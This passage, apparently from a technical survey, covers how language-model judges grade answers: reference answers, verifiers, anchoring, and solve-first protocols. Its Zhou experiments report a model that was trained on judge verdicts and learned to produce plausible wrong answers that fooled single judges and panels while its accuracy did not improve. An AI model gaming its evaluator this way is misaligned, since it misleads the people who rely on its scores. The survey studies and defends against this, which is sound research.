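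Many current models can "think", which means writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A judge that does this may work out the solution by itself and have less need of a reference. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two aids using three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from 2024, wrote the references. The results for the benchmark's reasoning questions were these:

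| Judge | Neither | Reference, no thinking | Thinking, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking improved accuracy more than a reference did at every model size, and the smallest model gained nothing from the reference. On safety questions, however, the 4B judge did better with a reference (90.0%) than with thinking (87.7%). Thinking also used more computation. On the reasoning questions, the 4B judge used 2.45 times as much as the plain version when it thought and 1.55 times as much when it read a reference.

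These references are a weaker aid than those in *No Free Labels*, because a model wrote them and Jayarao and colleagues do not describe any check of their correctness. Jayarao and colleagues also report no results for a judge that could think and had a reference, so their comparison shows that thinking can substitute for a reference on questions like these, but not whether a thinking judge would still benefit from one.

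Results with newer models suggest that the benefit of a reference depends on the question. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which give a quick verdict without written reasoning, on the answer pairs of JudgeBench. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 with thinking picked the correct answer 94.7% of the time, so a reference could have added at most about five points. With a reference, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, with no statistically clear difference from Opus. One small model, Kev-4B, scored 88.0% with a reference, compared with 66.6% for pairwise choice without one. It came close to Opus on most kinds of question but was well behind on code. A fast judge with a reference can therefore do nearly as well as a slow judge without one when a question has a single correct answer that a strong model can find.

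Thinking cannot replace information that the judge lacks. When Han and colleagues showed Opus 5.5 the database queries behind a system's answer about solar cells, it found some subtle mistakes by reasoning in writing, such as a query that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median. This reduced its false-positive rate on that system's answers from 46.6% to 26.0%. With the reference answer, the rate was 0.8%.

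## How does a judge with a reference answer still go wrong?

A judge with a correct reference can still misjudge whether the candidate's answer is equivalent to it. Even a perfect comparison can lead to a wrong verdict if the reference leaves out other correct answers. A judge also may not follow a reference that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give.

### Units, vague answers and hedges

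In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 100 judgments from each of three models that had graded answers to GSM8K word problems against an answer key. Google's Gemma 2 27B had a false-positive rate of 15% and Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of 4%, both with no false negatives. GPT-4o had no false positives but a false-negative rate of 10%. Every error involved units. The grading prompt listed "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" as equivalent, which helps with dollar signs but not with minutes and hours. Goldie and colleagues don't say how many of the candidate answers were wrong, so these percentages may be shares of all 100 judgments.

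Claude Opus 5.5 made few errors on the solar-cell questions, but its prompt also set a tolerance for numerical answers. Most answer keys have no such rule, and the right rule can depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a reference of 1 + π and a candidate of 1 + 3.14. The candidate is wrong if the question asks for an exact value but may be fine in an applied problem where a rounded π is expected. In another example, the reference is a torque of 6.79 Nm and the candidate gives 6.79, which is correct without the unit because the question asked for newton meters.

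Judges are often lenient with answers that are too vague. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The reference lists Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I, and they marked "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" wrong as underspecified. Overall, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones. Llama 3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%. Many teachers would accept the Tudor answer too, so some of these "errors" reflect a strict marking rule that the judges did not apply.

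A judge may also penalize an answer for hedging, even when its content matches the reference. For the price question, "I think it is 96" contains the right number, so a grader of correctness should accept it. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges favored answers without expressions of uncertainty.

Several of the older judges that Thakur and colleagues tested sometimes rejected even an answer that repeated a reference word for word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, reports that some reference-based graders have also accepted replies with no content.

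### Symbolic comparison and trained matchers

A program, rather than a general-purpose judge, can compare the candidate's answer with the reference. Math-Verify, a widely used library, extracts the candidate's final answer, parses it as mathematics and tests whether it equals the reference, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In another study, on the MATH-500 problem set, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

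These programs' results depend heavily on their settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or larger, so it will always wrongly accept such answers to questions that ask for an exact count.

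Programs that check answers do worst when the answers aren't formulas. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A program based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained to match answers accepted 78.7%. Most of the answers the program rejected were lists or free text. Some rejections may be right, since Gemini may have accepted wrong answers, but the gap between the checkers is too large for that to explain much of it.

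Trained matchers are language models, usually small, that learn from labeled examples to decide whether a candidate agrees with a reference. Zhao and colleagues collected accuracy figures for several of them on four benchmarks from 2025:

| Method | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
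| xVerify (8B, trained) | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier (32B, trained) | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| CoSineVerifier (4B, trained, with tools) | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini, prompted | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier (GPT-5.4 mini plus rules) | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

Math-Verify does badly here partly because the benchmarks cover much more than mathematics. GPT-5.4 mini, a general model with no special training for this task, roughly equals or beats the 32-billion-parameter matcher. A 4-billion-parameter matcher that can run calculations beats GPT-5.4 mini on all three benchmarks with a reported score.

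AutoVerifier combines a program with a judge. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 5,000 labeled examples, grouped its recurring mistakes and had GPT-5.5 write a rule for each group. Each rule returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The rule for the torque example accepts a bare number only if the question supplies the unit and the candidate gives a single final value. Zhao and colleagues kept a rule only if it caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. On the four benchmarks, the rules decided 32% of cases without calling the model. They matched the benchmark's label in all of those cases and prevented 149 errors the model would have made.

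Zhao and colleagues inspected 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to labeling problems or ambiguity rather than plain mistakes by the verifier. At around 93% accuracy, a verifier's score on these benchmarks therefore reflects disputes over what counts as equivalent as well as its skill.

A matcher can be very small. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a million combinations of question, candidate and reference. On the MATH benchmark, its verdicts matched labels from a larger language model 93.7% of the time, about the same as Qwen3 14B (93.6%) and far more often than a pipeline that used Math-Verify (73.3%). On CoQA, where the answer comes from a passage, it reached 88.2%, compared with 80.9% for Qwen3 14B and 67.0% for a program that measured overlapping words. Eleven people who checked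 a sample of the labels agreed with them 97.5% of the time.

Many of the programs' errors occur before the comparison, when they extract the answer from the candidate's text, so a benchmark scored this way partly measures whether models follow formatting instructions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and scored them with the programs. The largest Llama 3 model lost 30.4 points of measured accuracy on mathematics, 29.0 of them because the program could not find the model's answer. On multiple-choice tests, program scoring lowered Qwen3 32B's rank by about 18 places out of 36.

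### Why a match deserves more trust than a mismatch

Suppose a question asks for a country that borders Austria, and the reference lists only Germany and Italy. A judge that compares answers with the list perfectly will reject "Slovenia", which is correct. The judge can safely accept a matching answer if everything on the list is right, but it can safely reject other answers only if the list is complete, which is much harder to guarantee. Many factual questions have several acceptable answers, and some answers change after the list is written. Proofs have the same problem, since a correct proof may take a different route from the reference.

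Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared the verdicts of a judge that saw only the references with human judgments of factual correctness on 624 answers. The judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. The references were incomplete for most of those 66.

Raw counts like these depend on how many of the answers were correct, but a later test gives rates. Feng and colleagues sampled 998 new answers from EVOUNA, a dataset of answers to trivia and search questions, and had people research the facts behind 400 of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judging by the references alone, had a false-positive rate of about 3% and a false-negative rate of about 20%. EVOUNA's own labels record whether each answer agrees with the references. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the answers labeled correct were factually wrong, while about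 30% of those labeled incorrect were factually right. Matching answers to the references more accurately would not remove that 30%, because the references don't include those correct answers.

These results go against the usual finding that model judges are too generous. Gupta and Joshi suggest that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The results here are consistent with that, since the judge was asked whether answers agreed with a reference list that was too short.

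Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also distort decisions that rely on the grades. Feng and colleagues studied systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough, and used grades to choose the rule for calculating that confidence. They first graded by exact text match, which rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The rules chosen with those grades were too cautious. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, they let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the models' own stated confidence did, and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the harm was smaller and could be due to chance.

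FactForm, a proposed remedy, treats matches and mismatches differently. If the candidate answer matches a reference, FactForm accepts it unless it also contains a serious factual error. If it doesn't match, the judge consults a short note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence which evidence the note contains. On the 400 researched answers, FactForm cut the rate of strict errors from about 20% to 8%, but lenient errors rose from about 3% to 7%. The average of the two fell from 11.2% to 7.7%. In training, however, a model can learn to repeat whatever wrongly earns a reward, so the additional lenient errors could do more harm than the strict errors FactForm removes.

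FactForm also gives partial credit to incomplete answers and to answers less specific than the reference when the note doesn't settle the matter. In earlier versions, the judge's "partial", "coarser" and "cannot judge" verdicts often changed between runs. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so counting that verdict as a rejection would have added many strict errors.

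### When the judge does not believe the reference

Lee and colleagues tested what a judge does when the reference contradicts what the judge model learned in training. They took questions from NQ-Open and PopQA (general facts), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time), and replaced each correct reference with a false one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

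Each question had two candidates, one stating the true answer and one stating the false replacement. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against both references. The verdict that counted as right was always the one that followed the reference, so under the swapped reference a judge was supposed to accept 126 and reject 10. If A₀ is a judge's accuracy with the original references and Aₛ its accuracy with the swapped ones, the accuracy gap is

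gap = A₀ − Aₛ

A gap of zero means that the judge follows a false reference as faithfully as a true one. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns separate the swapped-reference results for true candidates, which the judge should have rejected under this rule, from those for false candidates, which it should have accepted.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | True candidates rejected | False candidates accepted |
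|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points. It rejected most candidates, both true and false, as if an answer had to be true and also agree with the reference. The small reasoning model accepted most candidates that met either condition. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to grading by its own knowledge, since it accepted 77% of the true candidates and rejected just over half of the false ones.

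GPT-5 was the only judge that followed the reference almost everywhere. Its gap was at most 2.8 points across all datasets and both kinds of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also had small gaps in most tests, but it lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open and 13.8 on SciQ with random swaps. The version without reasoning lost 49.3 on SciQ. Reasoning helped the 4B model much less. Size by itself did not help, as Qwen 2.5 32B had a larger gap than the 7B version on SciQ.

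Several comparisons suggest that the judges' own beliefs cause the failures. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer the judge itself had given, the gap nearly disappeared. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones. Plausible swaps usually lowered accuracy less than random ones. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

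One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore what it knows, and many grading prompts already include a similar instruction. Goldie and colleagues' prompt for factual questions forbids the judge to rely on its own knowledge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer checking in mathematics, includes a prompt telling GPT-4o that it need not answer the question itself. When Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to decide solely by the reference, its gap for random swaps on SciQ fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples of swapped references had almost no effect, leaving the gap at 49.2 points.

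Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets but widened it to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. A majority vote over several such runs barely changed that figure (65.4). Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one, the swapped reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues tried these remedies only on GPT-4o, so they may work differently on other judges.

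Whether GPT-4o made a mistake about Mowgli depends on its task. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge with a reference should follow it. Facts change and vary between regions, so the reference may be more current than the judge's memory, and some datasets use counterfactual answers to test whether a model can follow a given text. A judge that overrules the reference in such cases replaces the benchmark's standard with its own, and users who see only the final score will not know that it did.

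A judge is right to reject Bing Russell if its task is to check whether the candidate is true. Real answer keys contain errors, and a judge that follows those errors agrees less with experts. For a user who wants correct answers, GPT-5's near-perfect adherence to the key would be a weakness whenever the key is wrong.

The same data also give each judge's score by this second standard. A verdict that is right under a swapped reference is wrong about the facts, and vice versa, so a judge's factual accuracy is 100% minus its swapped-reference accuracy. On SciQ with random swaps, factual accuracy is 4.7% for GPT-5, 64.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 50.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o does no better than chance by either standard, because it rejects most true candidates for disagreeing with the reference and most false ones for being false.

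Random swaps overstate how often this would matter, since real answer keys rarely contain errors as obvious as naming an actor as the villain of *The Jungle Book*. Plausible swaps are closer to the errors a careless author might make, and with those swaps GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the false SciQ candidates that matched the reference. A grader could avoid the forced choice by asking separately whether the candidate agrees with the reference and whether the reference appears to be right. A program could then score by the first answer and send doubtful references to a person.

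## Why does the judge have to answer before it uses the candidate's answer?

Without an answer key, a judge has to decide for itself what is correct, and reading the candidate's answer first can influence that decision. Zhou measured this influence by training a model to win a judge's approval, then checking the judge's verdicts against an answer key it never saw.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

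In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen3-4B served as both student and judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and scored them without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to favor the accepted ones. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds. A program then compared the model's answers to 1,319 test questions with the hidden answer key.

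Zhou kept the student's accuracy near 20% by making it answer in a compact format with its reasoning switched off, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The same model got 93% right when it solved the questions as the judge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (one seed) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

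The model had learned to write wrong answers that its judge would accept, but it had not become better at mathematics. The wrong answers that passed after training contained arithmetic errors, but were neatly set out and shorter on average than those that passed before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient. The judge's verdicts therefore caused the problem, not the training method.

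How far a judge overstates accuracy depends on how many wrong answers it sees. If A is the true accuracy, F the false-positive rate and M the false-negative rate, the judge accepts a share A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F of all answers. Subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M

The gap can never exceed 1 − A. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its initial accuracy was 83.6% on a related set of questions, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated accuracy. The 74-point gap in the main experiment was therefore possible only because Zhou had made the model give mostly wrong answers.

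### Larger judges and panels

One might expect a stronger judge, or several judges from different companies, to catch these errors. Zhou had models that had not taken part in the training grade the same answers. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
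| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, so the model was exploiting more than a quirk of its own judge. If the three panel members erred independently, all of them would accept a wrong answer 47% of the time (90.6% × 56.8% × 91.8%). They actually did so 55% of the time, barely less often than Llama alone (56.8%).

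Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, then so is the panel, under any voting rule in which an additional vote to accept can't turn a pass into a fail. Unanimity and majority voting are both such rules. The proof simplifies by assuming that the judges share one signal of plausibility, but a further experiment fits this assumption. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

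Judges make the same mistakes even when nobody has trained a model to fool them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18.

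A panel can still be useful when no one is optimizing against it. Before any training against the panel, Zhou's three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%.

### Committing to an answer

Changing what the judge had to do before its verdict made a much larger difference than changing the judge. These are Qwen3-4B's false-positive rates on the answers written after training:

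| Protocol | Wrong answers accepted | Questions in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Recompute prompt | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first, candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The blind solver also accepted 97% of the correct answers, so it was not just rejecting everything. Llama 3.1 8B improved in the same way. It accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones when it scored candidates directly, but 91 points more often when it had to commit to its own answer first, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

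Zhou concludes that the judge may see the candidate's answer as long as it reaches its own answer independently. Under Zhou's bound on false positives, a judge that solves 93% of the questions by itself should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The rate was still ten times that limit with the recompute prompt, which told the judge to solve the problem and compare answers. Zhou calculates that an excess this large means at least 1.2 bits of information leaked from the candidate's answer into the judge's solution, provided the judge did follow those instructions.

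The judge may not have solved the problem before scoring the answer. Zhou's standard prompt already tells the judge to solve the problem independently, but it asks only for a structured reply of at most 256 tokens, with the score listed first. The recompute prompt tells the judge more firmly to solve first. If it kept the same reply format, the judge had nowhere to write its working before the score. The acceptance rule also differed, since only commit-first judging required a match.

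The comparison is therefore strong evidence that telling a judge to solve the problem achieves little when nothing makes it write down an answer and stick to it. It is weaker evidence about a judge that writes a full solution and then gives its own verdict, although GPT-4's copied miscount in 2023 shows that such a judge can fail too. The small sample matters less, because chance cannot explain a fall from 71.9% to 1.2%. The 128 questions had about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one of them, and the true rate could be a few times higher.

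### When a wrong answer in view affects the solving

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's committed answer was right 97% of the time even when it could see the candidate's answer, which suggests that reading a wrong solution did little to harm the model's own. But GSM8K is easy for this model, so the result may not carry over to harder problems.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested solving under harder conditions. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, then had 11 models solve them either alone or after reading a wrong draft. The prompt told the models to verify the draft before producing a new solution. The table gives some of the results on two high-school mathematics competitions from 2025:

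| Model | AIME, alone | AIME, wrong draft in view | HMMT, alone | HMMT, wrong draft in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The drafts affected how the models reasoned as well as how often they were right. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. After reading a wrong draft, models produced trees that were more like the draft's tree than the ones they produced without a draft.

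Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most benchmarks. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft itself, its new solutions were much worse than those it wrote without one. But the Nemotron models recovered part of their accuracy in such runs and sometimes did better than without a draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to start afresh after rejecting a draft, which helped but did not fully restore their accuracy.

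These models were solving problems, not judging answers, and the competition sets contained only 13 and 21 problems. Still, a commit-first judge that can see the candidate's answer is much like a model with a draft. On problems near the limit of its ability, the answer it commits to may already include a mistake taken from the candidate. Blind solving rules this out, and the judge loses nothing because it doesn't need the candidate's answer to solve the problem.

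### The blind verdict as a training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-training experiment with blind solving as the reward. Across three seeds, the blind solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the true acceptance rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. On the same questions, the judge that scored candidates directly had gone from accepting 65% of wrong answers to 89%. Blind solving therefore prevented a false impression of progress, but after two rounds the student's accuracy had hardly changed under either reward.

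Self-training against a judge went wrong less consistently in a replication with Gemma 3 12B as the student. When Gemma judged its own answers, the acceptance rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% with three of five seeds, while accuracy stayed near 24%. With the other two seeds, acceptance did not rise.

Zhou used Qwen3-4B as the solver for the blind reward. With all three seeds tested, the share of answers it accepted stayed within one item of Gemma's true accuracy. One of those seeds had not gone wrong under Gemma's own judging either, so only two show the blind reward preventing a failure. On the answers from those two seeds, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones when it scored them directly, but 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved blind. The blind solver could also reason at greater length, which probably explains part of the difference.

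The blind solver's answers serve as an answer key that is about 93% correct. The reward works as long as the solver and the student rarely make the same mistake.

### Choosing among programs

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the judge's favorite of N answers, also rewards answers for pleasing the judge, but without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with freedom to reason at length, and checked them with hidden unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its output. When the same model picked its favorite of the 16, the chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 points to 59.

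Two programs can't be compared the way two numerical answers, such as 96 and 100, can. The judge therefore committed to a sketch of an algorithm before scoring. In a control experiment, it committed to a complete, runnable program instead. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for the judge's pick out of 16 candidates.

| Judge | Direct scoring | Sketch first | Runnable program first |
|---|---|---|---|
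| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing to an answer first reduced the 8B judge's gap by 15 points (95% confidence interval: 6 to 24). The smallest judge did worse, which Zhou attributes to its own solutions being mostly wrong. Zhou writes that committing first helped every larger judge, but only the 8B result shows this, because the 4B and 14B judges have no direct-scoring figure for comparison.

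Even the smallest gap here is about 20 points, while error rates on GSM8K were near zero. The problems are harder, and without an exact match the judge has to decide whether the candidate agrees with its sketch. Rewording the prompt could not replace having the judge commit to an answer first. Llama 3.1 8B understated the pass rate of the programs it picked by 11 points under a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points under a lenient one.

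### Earlier scores as anchors

A previous grade can anchor a judge, as an answer can. Some systems send a revised text back to the judge with its previous score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts of decent quality from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. They drew that score at random from below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

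Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's results barely changed. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, stories and factual answers.

The size of the earlier score could make little difference. In a closer test on one story, GPT-4.1 had a 93% probability of giving a 5 without the note. With the note, it was almost certain to give a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also gave an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect, although calling the text a revision without giving a score generally had less effect.

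Step-by-step reasoning did not help. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion before scoring one summary, the drop caused by the note grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The score without the note rose from 4.25 to 4.46, while the score with the note stayed at about 3.8. When GPT-4.1 was warned to ignore earlier scores, the note still caused a drop of 0.46 points.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages whose correct labels were known because people had checked them for compliance with a company's rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For the other messages, the researchers assigned a wrong label and showed it to the model. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had labeled correctly on its own, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the wrong label. It switched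 20 of 149 (13.4%) when it reasoned step by step and 7 of 163 (4.3%) when it was given the warning.

The warning therefore worked for these labels but not for the scores, though each result comes from one model on one task. Removing the earlier grade from the prompt is more reliable than either instruction. None of the tests made the judge record its own grade before it saw the old one, so they did not test the equivalent of committing to an answer first.

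### Judges trained to solve first

Developers can also train a judge to work out the answer instead of prompting it to. Before 2024, most trained verifiers were classifiers that read a solution and produced a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, an early step toward this kind of training, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained small Gemma models to write out a check of the solution before judging whether it was correct.

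In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off if bought together. The candidate solution calculated $8 for the pair because it overlooked the word "each". A classifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier wrote that the step should come to $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. Using the verifier to choose among answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

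These verifiers check the candidate's steps one at a time, with the candidate's answer in view, and write the expected result of a step as they reach it, although Zhou describes them as solving before they judge. They do practice solving during training, because Zhang and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the training data. This improved verification, but too many solutions made it worse.

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge that compares two responses first decides whether the question calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. If it calls for reasoning, the judge writes a complete solution, marks off its final answer and uses that answer to evaluate both responses. The researchers first trained the judge on evaluations written by stronger models, then rewarded it for choosing the better response. On RM-Bench, which tests such choices, their best model scored 91.8% in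 mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with earlier bests of 73% and 63%.

Solving first may not account for most of this gain. In a separate comparison on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.3%. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised its score to 94.4%, and adding the instructions to sort the questions and write solutions or grading criteria raised it to 96.3%.

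A judge may also start solving problems without being rewarded for it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded judges only for correct and consistent verdicts, and they learned to write their own reference answers and compare the responses with them. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs with known right answers, up from 65.7% for the model it started from. On JudgeBench, where it had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders, the score rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. The judges also learned to set out criteria and recheck their work, so the share of the gain due to reference answers is unknown.

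*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judges use the solutions they can find. It measures how often several models chose the wrong response from a pair when they had answered the question correctly by themselves. The error rate ranged from 14% to 37%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some questions were multiple choice, so the models probably guessed a few of their correct answers, which would inflate these rates.

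One problem states that the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen 2.5 7B found this answer when it solved the problem. As a judge, however, it praised a response that arrived at (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticized the correct response for using (8, 2).

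Sun and colleagues trained this model to write its own solution before its verdict, with half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. For open-ended questions, a separate scoring model assessed the solution. They also tried each reward alone:

| Training reward | Accuracy on PPE Correctness | Solved questions judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
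| Own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, because that reward didn't train it to use the solution in its verdict. Rewarding both the solution and the verdict raised its average accuracy over four benchmarks from about 67% to 72.7%.

The trained judge still chose the wrong response on about a fifth of the questions it could solve, because it saw both responses while solving and could ignore its own answer. These questions have final answers that a program can match, so a program that compared the judge's separately written correct answers with the two responses would have picked the right response every time.

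## What happens when the judge's own solution is wrong?

If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, a wrong solution makes it reject every correct answer and accept any that repeats its mistake. The harm therefore depends on how often the judge is wrong and how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer.

### The error rates of a judge that matches answers

Suppose that each question has one correct answer and that the matching itself never fails. Let s be the judge's solve accuracy, c the share of candidates that are correct, and m the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Suppose also that the two models' successes are independent, so the judge is as likely to solve a question that the candidate got wrong as one that it got right. There are four cases:

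| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | Accepts | Rejects |
| Judge wrong | Rejects | Accepts with probability m |

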